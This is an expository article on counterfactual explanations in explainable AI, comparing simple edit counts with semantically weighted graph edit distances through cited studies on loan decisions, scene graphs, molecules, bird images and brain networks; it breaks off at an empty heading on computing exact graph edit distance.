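# Edit counts and semantic edit costs in judging counterfactual explanations

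## Counterfactual explanations and why they should be small

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change in an input for a computer model to produce a different decision. It consists of a changed version of the input, which receives a different decision from the same model, and the changes themselves. Such explanations belong to explainable AI, the branch of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Researchers usually judge these explanations by size and prefer the one that changes the input least. Size can be measured by counting the changes or by estimating how much they alter the input, and the two measures can favour different explanations.

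*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the best-known example of a counterfactual explanation. A bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, but would have granted it had the income been £45,000. The applicant learns one fact on which the refusal depended without learning anything about the inside of the model, which may hold millions of interacting numbers. The applicant can use that fact to contest the decision or to apply again with better prospects. Many other changes might also have reversed the decision. The paper borrows the notion of the "closest possible world" from philosophy to define the ideal explanation as the one that describes theLEAST departure from the facts that would change the decision.

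We can ask the same question about a picture. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a person on a motorbike "driver". For the label to become "pedestrian", the person would presumably have to stand beside the motorbike instead of riding it. Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Choose your Data Wisely*, using 190 web photographs of people riding bicycles or motorbikes and 69 of people with parked ones. They asked the reverse question, what would change a "pedestrian" picture into a "driver" one. The most frequent change by a wide margin was adding that the person rides a wheeled vehicle, and the next was adding that they wear a helmet. Because the researchers had sorted the photographs by hand, they were explaining their own decisions. The experiment is therefore a fair check on whether the method finds the obvious answer, but it provides no evidence about any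 neural network.

### The closest input that flips the decision

Let f be the model, x the original input and y′ the decision one would like to see instead. The counterfactual is the input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d is some measure of distance between the two inputs. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, report that this basic form is still in wide use. They add that the right distance depends heavily on the domain and may take expert knowledge to choose, although many toolboxes simply default to a standard geometric one.

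Wachter and colleagues solve a softened version of the problem by turning the training of a neural network around. Training adjusts the network's weights while the data stay fixed; here the weights stay fixed and the procedure adjusts the input. It looks for the x′ with the lowest value of

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows when the output misses the target, and the second grows when x′ moves away from the original. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the procedure raises it step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

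Changing the distance function d can nearly reverse the advice, as their own trial shows. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would bring a given student's prediction to the average. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared Euclidean distance led to a grade average of 8.4, which is far off the scale, and an exam score of 20.6. When they scaled each difference by how much the feature varies among students, the same model moved the same student's grade average only to 2.9 and raised the exam score to 34.1.

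### Validity, proximity and sparsity

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the changed input the desired decision. Over a set of inputs, validity is the share for which this happens, also known as the flip rate. Proximity measures how much the features change, and sparsity measures how many of them change. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, still uses these measures, scoring validity as a success rate, proximity as a distance and sparsity as the fraction of features modified. It also scores plausibility, or how well the changed input fits the distribution of real data.

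Proximity, or how little the features move, is easy to confuse with sparsity, or how few of them change. In *NICE*, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) compare advice to earn $200 more with advice to earn $10,000 more. Each changes one feature, so they are equally sparse, though any applicant would call the first change smaller. The two measures can also rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose incomes span £100,000 and loan terms span 20 years, and let distance be the sum of each feature's move as a fraction of its span. Raising income by £15,000 changes one feature and covers a distance of 0.15. Raising income by £5,000 and shortening the loan by a year covers only 0.10 but changes two features, so this explanation is better on proximity and worse on sparsity.

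*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds both aims in the literature, with some methods minimising the set of changed features and others allowing broader changes so long as the total shift stays small. Brughmans and colleagues ran versions of their algorithm tuned for each aim on 40 tabular datasets, and the two versions often produced the same explanation. This may be partly due to the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute differences, each divided by the feature's typical spread, because minimising such a sum tends to leave most features unchanged.

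Validity conflicts with keeping the change small. The paper *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes an R package, points out that an input close to the original tends to get a similar prediction, which may be far from the desired one. A change that doesn't flip the decision is worthless as a counterfactual, however small it is.

One reason to prefer small changes is that they are easier to read. Brughmans and colleagues trace the preference for sparse explanations to psychological research which finds that people can process only five to nine pieces of information at once. This research concerns human capacity in general, and they also cite studies in which users preferred more complex explanations. It therefore supports little more than a presumption in favor of small changes.

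Small changes also isolate what mattered. If a counterfactual changes the applicant's income, job and address together, nobody can tell which change the model responded to, whereas a change to income alone shows that income made the difference. But a counterfactual identifies only some of the facts on which a decision depends, so Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves the applicant's race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. They also doubt that the smallest change is always the most useful, since the applicant may be unable to make it, and suggest offering several different counterfactuals.

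### Generating an input or retrieving one

A method can generate the changed input by altering the original until the decision flips, as the procedure of Wachter and colleagues does. Or it can search a collection of real examples for the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the example closest to the original that the model puts in another class, and list the differences between the two.

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) describe a weakness of each method in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*. Retrieval depends on what is in the collection, and if nothing there is close to the original, the list of differences is long. Generation works for far more inputs but may produce things that could not exist. The paper cites work by Laugel and colleagues in which up to 30% of the generated explanations in some domains fell outside the distribution of the data.

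The algorithm of Brughmans and colleagues combines the two. It retrieves the nearest unlike neighbour and copies that neighbour's values into the original case, one feature at a time. At each step it picks the feature that scores best on the chosen aim, and it stops as soon as the decision flips. It always finds an answer, because copying every differing value produces the neighbour itself. However, the resulting mixture, unlike the neighbour, may not resemble any real case.

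With images, retrieval avoids the need to generate a convincing new picture. The retrieved picture is also valid by construction, because the model has already put it in the other class. The listed differences between the two pictures are less well supported as an explanation. Dervakos and colleagues imagine a picture of an animal in a forest, which a classifier labels "wild animal", and a retrieved picture of an animal in a bedroom, labelled "domestic animal". The explanation is to replace the forest with a bedroom. They concede that they cannot make that change in the first picture and show the result to the classifier, so finding out whether the bedroom alone would flip the decision takes separate tests of fidelity.

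### Graphs and the three kinds of edit

A list of differences has to be expressed in some kind of unit. For a loan application, the units are the boxes on the form. A photograph is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel corresponds to a concept such as "forest". This is why graphs are used, which consist of nodes and the edges that connect them. A scene graph represents each object in an image as a node and each relation between objects as a labelled edge. For example, an edge labelled "riding" might connect a man node to a motorbike node.

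The edges carry information that a list of objects leaves out. The "driver" and "pedestrian" photographs both contain people and vehicles, and differ only in the relation between them. In *Structure Your Data*, Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with scene graphs that a program extracted from the photographs. For each image, their method retrieves the nearest graph in the other class. The typical changes from "pedestrian" to "driver" were to add a man on a bike and a helmet on a head, and to remove the seat on a bike, which a rider would cover. When they counted changes to the objects alone, they got mostly noise. For instance, the additions included wheels, which are common in both classes.

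Molecules fit the same scheme, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. In *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022) imagine a system predicting that the antibiotic cephalexin will not cure a certain infection. The counterfactual to cephalexin is amoxicillin, a related drug, and the explanation consists of the changes between them, which are removing certain atoms and re-forming a six-sided ring as a five-sided one.

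An edit is one insertion, deletion or substitution of a node, an edge or a label. Adding a helmet to a scene is an insertion, removing a seat is a deletion, and relabelling the forest as a bedroom is a substitution. An edit path is a set of edits that turns one graph into another, and the graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of any such path. Some methods in the survey by Prado-Romero and colleagues add and remove both nodes and edges, while others can only remove edges. The latter cannot produce a counterfactual for inputs where no removal of edges flips the decision.

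### When the smallest change explains nothing

*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) gives a stronger reason for using graphs than their convenience for describing pictures. It starts with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the model misclassifies them with great confidence. To find one, an attacker looks for the input closest to the original that the model puts in a different class. This is mathematically identical to the optimisation problem for counterfactual explanations. The same computation that tells the loan applicant something useful produces a baffling failure when applied to the pixels of a photograph.

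Wachter and colleagues had noticed that counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples, and proposed two reasons why they differ. First, work on adversarial examples tends to use distance functions that spread small changes over many variables, while a good explanation changes only a few. Second, the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world.

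Browne and Swift reject both. They answer the first with experiments by Su and colleagues, in which changing a single pixel was enough to move most images into at least one wrong class. Such a change is as sparse as possible and people can see it, yet it explains nothing. They answer the second by pointing out that people live among manipulated images, and that adversarial pictures still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

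The remaining problem, on this account, is the semantic one of whether the changed features mean anything to the person who receives the explanation. Income means something to a loan applicant, but the redness of a particular pixel means nothing to anyone, and the things a person would mention about a building or a car are spread across thousands of pixels. Computationally, a list of pixel values is no different from a list of meaningful features, so refining the computation will not supply the meaning. It has to come from the way the input is described, or from inside the network if researchers can work out what its internal units stand for.

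The equivalence of the two problems follows from their definitions, but the conclusion about semantics depends on ruling out two alternatives, and the case against the second is weaker. Browne and Swift allow that there may be some truth in the second alternative, and it still matters when the features are meaningful. For example, Brughmans and colleagues mention a counterfactual that would have a loan applicant wait until the age of 140, which is easy to understand but impossible to act on. Meaning therefore seems necessary for an explanation but not sufficient for a good one.

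An experiment by Delaney and colleagues supports a similar conclusion. They showed 42 people handwritten digits that a neural network had misread and asked them to redraw each one so that the network would get it right. The participants' edits were larger than those of the standard algorithm and brought the digit closer to a typical example of the correct class. Such an edit changes many pixels but may still amount to one meaningful change, such as closing a loop.

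Dervakos and colleagues conclude that "minimal" should refer to the meaning of the input and not to its raw features. This requires describing a picture by named objects and relations, so that every edit concerns something a person can recognise, and measuring how large each edit is. Dimitriou and colleagues want replacing a man with a woman to count as a smaller edit than replacing a man with a helmet, although each is a single substitution.

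## What an edit count measures and what it leaves out

An edit count is the number of edits between an input and its counterfactual. It is easy to check, and because every edit has the same weight, researchers don't have to judge how much each change matters. They still have to define what qualifies as an edit, and their definitions differ.

### The counts in use

The simplest case is a collection of graphs that all have the same nodes, so that only the edges can differ. Abrate, Preti and Bonchi (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density*, explain decisions about brain scans in this way. Each node stands for a region of the brain, and an edge joins two regions whose activity is correlated. If E is the set of edges in the original graph and E′ the set in the counterfactual, the count is

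d(G, G′) = |E \ E′| + |E′ \ E|

which is the number of edges removed plus the number added. Abrate and colleagues report this number divided by the number of edges that occur in either graph:

d(G, G′) / |E ∪ E′|

The ratio is 0 for identical graphs and 1 for graphs with no edge in common. Suppose a graph has 10 edges and the explanation removes two and adds three. The count is 5, and the two graphs contain 13 different edges between them, so the ratio is 5/13, or 0.38. The brain networks in one of their datasets have 665 edges on average, and the same edits to a graph of that size would give 5/668, which is less than 0.01. The ratio helps to compare explanations across graphs of different sizes, but the reader still has to understand five changes in both cases. The count and the ratio both ignore changes to nodes and labels, and neither depends on whether the five edges are in one part of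 the brain or spread across several.

Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2023), in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, count more kinds of edit: adding or removing a node or an edge, and changing a node's label. They take the smallest number of these edits that turns one graph into the other and divide it by the total number of nodes and edges in both graphs, so that graphs of different sizes can be compared.

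For scene graphs, Dimitriou and colleagues count all insertions, deletions and substitutions of objects and relations. They count the edits on the path with the lowest total semantic edit cost, so the total may be higher than the smallest possible count. None of these totals reflects how much a new label differs in meaning from the old one.

### The count depends on the description

Huang and colleagues give an example in which a classifier labels formaldehyde as mutagenic and formic acid as non-mutagenic. They describe the change from the first molecule to the second as four edits, removing one edge and adding one node and two edges. Their list of permitted edits also allows the change to be made in three, by relabeling a hydrogen atom as oxygen, adding a new hydrogen node, and adding an edge between the two. A chemist would see a single change, the replacement of a hydrogen atom with a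 hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom with a hydrogen attached). If the graph's nodes were chemical groups instead of atoms, the count would be one.

Abrate and colleagues argue that single edges are too fine a unit for explaining decisions about brains. Their methods change larger structures until the decision flips. One opens and closes triangles of connected regions, and another removes and adds cliques, which are groups of regions all connected to one another. For a patient whom the classifier had labelled autistic, the clique method changed connections mostly within a few areas, while a search that flipped single edges spread its changes over most of the brain. The researchers could summarise the clique result in one sentence, saying that with less activation in the frontal lobe and more co-activation in three other areas, the classifier would have labelled the patient typically developed.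 The clique method generally alters more edges and so does worse on the edge count, although its explanations may be easier to read. The evidence that they are easier to read is thin, since the researchers judged this themselves from a few patients' networks.

Counts for images depend even more on a technical choice. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) define the minimum-edit counterfactual problem as finding the fewest regions of a picture that must be replaced with regions from a picture of another class to change the classifier's answer. Partway through its processing, the network represents the picture as a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers, and an edit overwrites one of these cells with a cell from the other picture. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the procedure tests each swap on its own, keeps the one that most raises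 the probability of the new class, and repeats this until the decision changes. Because it commits to one swap at a time, it may miss a smaller combination that would also change the decision.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, developed this into the region-swap method, which draws on several pictures of the other class and favours swaps between matching body parts. They tested it on a dataset of 200 bird species with two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. On average, the decision flipped after 3.2 swaps with ResNet-50 and 3.9 with VGG-16. They had first taken the ResNet-50 grid from a later layer, which gave an average of 8.0 swaps. Changing the layer cut the count by more than half, although the photographs and the classifier's decisions about them stayed the same.

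The same experiments show that a low count can hide implausible swaps. When Vandenhende and colleagues used a single source picture and ignored body parts, explanations for VGG-16 needed an average of 5.5 swaps, but only 8.3% of the swaps matched on a labelled body part. Other swaps could put a head where a wing had been. Favouring matching parts raised the share to 22.0% and the count to 6.8. That share understates the true agreement because the labels mark only one point on each part. Still, the search reached the lower count partly through swaps that people would not see as sensible changes to a bird.

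More recent work still reports the edit count beside scores for matching parts. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, found that the region-swap method sometimes exchanges patches that look alike but lie outside the animal. When they confined the swaps to the animal, the average edit count for ResNet-50 on the bird photographs fell from 3.2 to 3.0, and the share of swaps between matching parts fell slightly, from 30.2% to 29.1%.

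### Differences that a description hides

A description can also omit a difference, and the edit count for that difference is then zero. The set-based method of Dervakos and colleagues describes a picture by sets of concepts, and a set contains each of its members only once. Dimitriou and colleagues point out that a picture of one man riding a bike and a picture of tens of cyclists therefore get the same description, and the method treats them as equally good counterfactuals. In a scene graph, each further cyclist adds at least a man, a bike and the edge between them, so nine more cyclists make at least 27 edits. This larger count is better if the classifier is separating quiet streets from bicycle races, because the number of cyclists matters there, but that number may be irrelevant if the classifier is separating riders from pedestrians.

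Their second example is a picture of a man riding a bike, with a helmet in the picture that he is not wearing. A picture of a rider with his helmet on would contain the same three objects, so a list of objects would show nothing to change. The scene graphs would differ by one edge, labelled "wearing", between the man and the helmet. If the classifier is judging whether the man is riding safely, that edge may be the whole explanation.

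The set-based method can partly make up for this by folding a relation into a concept, so that "wearing a helmet" becomes a property of the man. This let Dervakos and colleagues find helmets among the changes from "pedestrian" to "driver". It fails when a picture contains two objects of the same kind. Dimitriou and colleagues imagine a person sitting on a motorbike inside a shop, with another motorbike on the street outside. After folding, the description lists a person riding a motorbike, a motorbike in a store and a motorbike on a road. It doesn't show which motorbike the person is on, so the person could be a driver or a customer trying out a motorbike.

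A weakness of scene graphs is that the edit count can depend partly on how the photographer framed the picture. Dimitriou and colleagues built a graph for each bird photograph by linking a central bird node to the bird's parts and each part to its attributes. A part that is out of view gets no node, so two photographs of the same bird can differ by several edits if only one shows the legs and tail.

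### One edit or many

Dimitriou and colleagues use a case from the bird dataset to argue that a very low edit count can be misleading. The classifier has labelled a bird a Gray Catbird, and the explanation must show what would change the label to Mockingbird. The region-swap method reports one edit, adding a striped pattern to the wing. Dimitriou and colleagues made this edit to the Catbird's annotated attributes, then checked whether each pair of attributes in the altered bird occurs in any Mockingbird in the data. They list nine pairs that occur in none, such as a ring around the eye together with a grey breast, so the altered bird matches no Mockingbird in the data. Their own graph-based method retrieves a real Mockingbird and lists every difference, so its counterfactual is always a bird that exists.

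The test would be more convincing with a baseline count of the pairs found in one genuine Mockingbird but in none of the others. There might be some, because the dataset has only about 59 photographs per species and each bird has many attributes.

A stronger reply is that the test compares the explanation with real birds, although the explanation is about a classifier. If one swap flips the decision, then one edit correctly describes what it takes to change the classifier's output, even if no real bird has that combination of features. A classifier that labels a Catbird with striped wings as a Mockingbird has a defect that its developers would want to know about. Listing every difference between a Catbird and a real Mockingbird could obscure that defect, because the classifier may not respond to some of those differences.

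Abrate and colleagues show roughly how many unnecessary edits such a list can contain. They retrieved the nearest brain network in the other class, then undid as many of its differences from the original as they could while keeping the new decision. The untrimmed counterfactuals were very far from the originals, but the trimmed ones were much closer than those from the other methods they tested.

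However, one swap may not have flipped the decision about the Catbird. Vandenhende and colleagues base their verbal explanations on the single best swap, but it took 3.2 swaps on average to change the prediction of ResNet-50, the classifier they used for this. Zhang and colleagues note that evaluations of the first swap alone do not check whether the prediction changes. Dimitriou and colleagues read the striped wing as a claim that stripes are sufficient, but the method does not establish that.

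The phrase "striped wing" may also understate what a swap changes. It names the attribute that contributed most to the new decision, but in one example from Vandenhende and colleagues, the wings differed in colour as well as pattern. Each cell in the ResNet-50 grid can also draw on an area 299 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel pictures, so overwriting one cell can bring in information from well beyond the wing. The count of one refers to cells, and a cell does not correspond to a fixed number of bird attributes.

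### Whether small explanations reach the relevant part

Nobody can say for certain which features should decide the class of a photograph, so researchers build artificial graphs in which they know the answer. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, used four such datasets, along with one of molecules and two of sentences. Each artificial graph has 25 nodes and consists of a random network with a small attached pattern, or motif, that determines the graph's class. In the first dataset, the motif is either a ring of five nodes or a "house", which is the same ring with one extra edge across it. The second dataset adds a class of incomplete motifs with one edge missing, and the other two add motifs in which every node is connected to every other.

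The comparison covers five published methods for explaining classifiers of whole graphs. CF² only removes edges. D4Explainer, RSGG-CE and GIST can also add them, each using a different generative modelling technique. GCFExplainer, by Huang and colleagues, looks for a few counterfactuals that serve many inputs. Villia and colleagues also ran an exhaustive baseline, which tries combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until the decision flips.

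Explanation size is the number of edges added or removed. Motif proximity is the share of these edits that touch the motif. Minimality is the share of all subsets of an explanation's edits that leave the decision unchanged when applied to the original graph. A score of 1 means that no smaller part of the explanation would have been enough to change the decision. The table gives the average size, then the motif proximity, for the four artificial datasets.

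| Method | Ring or house | With incomplete motifs | Three motifs | Four motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive baseline | 1 / 0.60 | 1 / 0.24 | 1.27 / 0.60 | 1.24 / 0.65 |
| GCFExplainer | 4.3 / 0.45 | 1.44 / 0.40 | 1 / 0.53 | 1 / 0.57 |
| CF² | 5.06 / 0.59 | 1.8 / 0.59 | 12.91 / 0.60 | 6.82 / 0.97 |
| D4Explainer | 36.72 / 0.44 | 1 / 0.39 | 8.39 / 0.41 | 5.77 / 0.42 |
| RSGG-CE | 8.53 / 0.32 | 8.37 / 0.26 | 8.44 / 0.27 | 4.29 / 0.27 |
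| GIST | 29.64 / 0.27 | 29.86 / 0.27 | 31.41 / 0.31 | 31.09 / 0.30 |

Villia and colleagues write that the baseline's motif proximity is low and conclude that high validity and small size are not enough to judge an explanation. Their figures only partly fit this description, since the baseline ranks first or ties for first on two datasets, second on another, and last only on the dataset with incomplete motifs.

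The first dataset shows why the conclusion still holds. The baseline flipped the decision for every graph in it with one edit. A single edit that respects the rule was always available, because adding or removing one edge turns a ring into a house or a house into a ring. Yet in 40% of the graphs, the edge the baseline changed did not touch the motif. On the dataset with incomplete motifs, this happened in 76% of the graphs. The edit count is one whether the edge is in the motif or elsewhere, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

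Some of the proximity scores are also less impressive than they look. If an edit counts as touching the motif whenever it involves at least one of the motif's five nodes, 110 of the 300 possible node pairs qualify, or 37%. RSGG-CE and GIST score below that on all four datasets.

An edit outside the motif can still accurately show how the classifier behaves, as a single swap can in the Catbird example. A house has one more edge than a ring, so a classifier that relies partly on the total number of edges might change its prediction when an edge is added anywhere. Motif proximity measures agreement with the rule that generated the data, and the classifier may have learned a different rule.

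Size is also a poor guide to proximity among the published methods. On the dataset with three motifs, CF² made about 13 edits and GCFExplainer only one, but a larger share of CF²'s edits touched the motif. Villia and colleagues also tested classifiers that label single nodes within a large graph. On one artificial dataset, CF-GNNExplainer, which removes edges, averaged 1.10 edits and D4Explainer averaged 34.9, but their proximity scores were almost identical, at 0.635 and 0.637. On another, CF-GNNExplainer made one edit and scored 0.589, while CF² made 4.65 and scored 0.984.

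Minimality detects a different fault. D4Explainer's explanations with 34.9 edits scored 0.000, so almost any part of them would have flipped the decision, which is strong evidence of padding. But the exhaustive baseline scores 1 on every dataset only because it tries smaller sets of edits before larger ones, and its single edges outside the motif also score 1.

The averages also depend on which explanations are included. On one of the sentence datasets, CF²'s explanations have an average size of 1.6 and D4Explainer's have an average of 8.15, but CF² found a counterfactual for only 1% of the graphs, while D4Explainer found one for 82%. A method can therefore have a small average because it fails on the difficult inputs. For methods that produce several counterfactuals per input, Villia and colleagues report the size of the best one. On the dataset with three motifs, GCFExplainer's best explanation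 had one edit, while the first one it found had 30 on average.

### Wrong units and equal weights

An edit count can mislead because it counts the wrong units or because it gives equal weight to units that differ in importance. The unworn helmet is an example of the first error. If the description contains no relation between the man and the helmet, there is no edit to weight, and the remedy is a better description. The second error can occur even with a complete scene graph, where changing a man into a woman counts the same as changing a man into a helmet. Separate scores for nodes, edges and edge types would not help, because both edits relabel a node. The remedy is a semantic cost, which weights a substitution by how far apart the two labels are in meaning.

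## How graph edit distance turns edit costs into a distance

Most explanations contain several edits, so prices for single edits are useful only with a rule for combining them. Graph edit distance (GED), the lowest total cost of any edit path, is such a rule, and Alberto Sanfeliu and King-Sun Fu formalised it in 1983. For two graphs G and H,

GED(G, H) = min over P ∈ Ψ(G, H) of Σ c(e), summed over the edits e in P

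where Ψ(G, H) is the set of all edit paths from G to H, and c is the edit cost function. Blumenthal (2019), in *New Techniques for Graph Edit Distance Computation*, requires that no price be negative and that replacing a label with itself cost nothing. A path must delete a node's edges before it deletes the node.

Two graphs have infinitely many edit paths between them, because a path may insert a node and delete it again. Algorithms therefore search a finite set of node maps. A node map pairs each node of G with a node of H or marks it for deletion, and it marks the unpaired nodes of H for insertion. The node map also determines the edge edits. If an edge joins two nodes in G and another edge joins their partners in H, the first edge becomes the second. The map deletes every other edge of G and inserts every other edge of H.

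Blumenthal gives an example with two distorted drawings of letters, whose nodes are points and whose edges are lines between them. Moving a point costs 0.75 times the distance moved, inserting or deleting a point costs 0.675, and inserting or deleting a line costs 0.425. One node map moves four points at a combined cost of 1.098, deletes a fifth point, deletes one line and inserts another. The resulting path has seven edits and a total cost of 2.623. The GED cannot be higher than that, but it would be lower if another map gave a path with a lower cost.

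### Uniform cost gives the smallest count

If every edit has a cost of one, the cost of a path is the number of its edits, and GED is the smallest possible edit count. Huang and colleagues use the term in this sense. The edit count and GED therefore differ only when the edit cost function changes.

A change with more edits can have a smaller distance even when no one has chosen the edit costs to reflect meaning. JuliaHub's *Edit distance* documents a function for the Julia programming language that by default assigns a cost of 1 to inserting or deleting a node and 0.5 to substituting one. Under these defaults, three substitutions give a distance of 1.5, while two insertions give a distance of 2.

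### When a substitution is worth its price

Suppose G is a single isolated node labelled "man" and H is a single isolated node labelled "helmet". A path can substitute the label at price s, or delete the old node at price d and insert the new one at price i. The distance is the smaller of s and d + i, so the best path substitutes only if

s ≤ d + i

When all edit costs are 1, the lowest-cost path is one substitution, with a total cost of 1. When substitution costs 5 and deletion and insertion cost 2 each, a deletion and an insertion together cost 4, which is less than the cost of substituting. The lowest-cost path then has two edits instead of one, even though the graphs are the same.

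The sum d + i also limits how much a difference in meaning can affect the distance. Suppose a semantic cost function assigns a cost of 1 to changing a man into a woman, 9 to changing a man into a helmet and 14 to changing a man into a motorbike, with deletion and insertion still at 2 each. For isolated nodes, the last two changes both give a distance of 4, even though one is more drastic than the other.

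Edges raise the ceiling. If the node has k edges, deleting it means deleting those edges as well and adding them again to the new node. When the rest of the graph stays the same, substitution is therefore the better choice if

s ≤ d + i + k(dₑ + iₑ)

where dₑ and iₑ are the prices of deleting and inserting an edge. One set of prices that Blumenthal lists for molecules charges 6 for substituting an atom, 2 for deleting or inserting one, and 1 for deleting or inserting a bond. Under these prices, deletion and insertion are cheaper for an isolated atom (4 against 6), the two routes tie for an atom with one bond, and substitution is cheaper for an atom with two. Whether an explanation lists a replacement or a removal and an addition can thus depend on how many connections the object has.

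Edit costs can produce ties by design. In another set from Blumenthal's list, substituting an atom costs 5.5 and deleting or inserting one costs 2.75. Exchanging an isolated atom then costs 5.5 whether it is done by one substitution or by a deletion and an insertion, so the lowest-cost path has one edit or two depending on how the software breaks the tie.

### Three figures that are easy to confuse

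Comparing two graphs under a semantic cost function can produce three different numbers. For the isolated node with edit costs of 5, 2 and 2, the smallest possible number of edits is 1, which is the GED under uniform cost. The lowest-cost path has 2 edits and a total cost of 4, which is the GED under the semantic cost function. The count of 2 is not the GED under either cost function.

The lowest-cost path can have more edits than the path with the fewest edits, but the range of edit costs limits how many more. If every edit costs at least m and at most M, the path with the fewest edits costs at most M per edit. The lowest-cost path costs no more than that path in total and at least m per edit, so it has at most M/m times as many edits as that path. With edit costs between 2 and 5, the limit is 2.5 times as many.

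*Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of edits and GED in separate columns. For 500 densely connected scene graphs, the counterfactuals from its best-performing network needed 15.3 edits on average and had an average GED of 105.2, or about 6.9 per edit. The edits were chosen using semantic edit costs, not to minimise their number, so fewer edits might be enough to turn one graph into the other. It would therefore be unfair to compare the 15.3 with the smallest possible count reported for another method.

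### How prices choose the matching

Bunke's *Error-Tolerant Graph Matching* gives an example in which the best matching between two graphs changes twice as the edit costs change. The first graph has two nodes labelled X, joined by an edge labelled a, and a node labelled Y, joined to each X by an edge labelled b. The second graph has the same two X nodes and the same edge between them, plus a Y joined to each X by an edge labelled c and a Z joined to each X by an edge labelled b.

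The X nodes match in every case, but an edit path can handle the first graph's Y in three ways. It can turn the node into the second graph's Z and keep its edges, keep the label Y and change both edges, or delete the node and insert the second graph's Y and Z as new nodes. The table gives the number of edits and the total cost of each option under three cost functions, all of which assign a cost of 1 to any insertion or deletion.

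| The first graph's Y | Edits | All substitutions cost 1 | Node substitution costs 3, edge substitution 1 | All substitutions cost 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| becomes Z | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| remains Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| disappears | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The lowest-cost edit path is different in each column, and its number of edits rises from 4 to 5 to 9. A person who saw only that path would get a different explanation of the same pair of graphs from each column.

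Many changes to the edit costs leave the best matching unchanged. Bunke (1999), in *Error correcting graph matching*, proved that for any cost function, infinitely many others lead to the same best matching for every pair of graphs. Simple arithmetic explains some of these cases. The number of deleted nodes minus the number of inserted nodes always equals the difference in size between the two graphs, so each extra deletion requires an extra insertion. If each kind of edit has a fixed cost, the deletion and insertion costs can therefore affect the best matching only through their sum. A cost of 3 for a deletion and 1 for an insertion gives the same matching as a cost of 2 for each, though the totals may differ.

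In *On the Graph Edit Distance cost*, Solé-Ribalta, Serratosa and Sanfeliu show how the best matching between two graphs depends on the edit costs. They keep the substitution costs fixed and vary the cost of inserting or deleting a node and the cost of inserting or deleting an edge. The total cost of any matching is a linear function of these two costs, so a straight line separates the values that favour one matching from those that favour another. These lines divide the plane of possible costs into polygons, each with its own best matching. A small change in the costs therefore alters the distance but not the list of edits, unless it crosses a boundary between polygons. For some pairs of letter drawings, the matching that best preserves the structure is not the one that best preserves the labels, and Solé-Ribalta and colleagues conclude that the user then has to decide which matters more.

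At one extreme, prices can make the labels' similarity irrelevant. Bunke (1997), in *On a Relation Between Graph Edit Distance and Maximum Common Subgraph*, considered a cost function under which changing a label is never worthwhile. If inserting or deleting a node costs 1 and its edges are free, then

GED(G, H) = |G| + |H| − 2|M|

where the bars stand for the number of nodes and M is the maximum common subgraph, the largest piece that occurs in both graphs with identical labels. In the example above, M is the pair of X nodes, so the distance is 3 + 4 − 4 = 3. The best matching follows the common subgraph in the same way whenever deletion plus insertion costs less than any substitution. Under such prices, a woman is no better a match for a man than a helmet is.

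### When GED is a metric

A metric is a distance that is never negative, is zero only between identical objects, is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going through a third object is never shorter than going directly. GED over all edit paths satisfies the triangle inequality automatically, because joining the lowest-cost path from G to K to the lowest-cost path from K to H gives a path from G to H, so the distance from G to H cannot exceed the sum of their costs. The other properties follow if every real change has a positive cost and every edit has the same cost as its reverse.

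Researchers have often required that a substitution cost no more than a deletion plus an insertion. The argument about joining paths does not use this requirement, so costs of 5 for substitution, 2 for deletion and 2 for insertion still give a metric. That argument does not automatically cover algorithms that search only node maps, because a map changes each label in a single step. Their exact minimum still satisfies the triangle inequality if a direct replacement never costs more than reaching the same result through other edits.

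Graph edit distance is asymmetric when insertion and deletion have different costs. Jain, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Edit Distance with General Costs Using Neural Set Divergence*, use costs of 3 for deleting a node, 2 for deleting an edge and 1 for adding either. With these costs, removing a helmet and its "wearing" edge from a scene costs 5, and adding them costs 2. This could be useful where removing something is harder than adding it. They also prove that the best matching from graph H to graph G is the reverse of the best matching from G to H, so the direction changes the total cost but not which nodes are paired.

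A failure of the triangle inequality matters more for counterfactuals found by retrieval, because some search methods rely on the inequality to skip candidates. If a stored graph is 10 away from the input and a candidate is 3 away from the stored graph, the candidate must be at least 7 away from the input, so a search that has already found a graph at distance 6 can skip it. Serratosa, Cortés and Moreno (2016), in *Graph edit distance or graph edit pseudo-distance?*, found experimentally that in most cases GED did not satisfy the inequality, so such searches do not always return the closest graph. The argument about joining paths does not guarantee the inequality when software approximates the minimum.

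### Why exact GED is hard to compute

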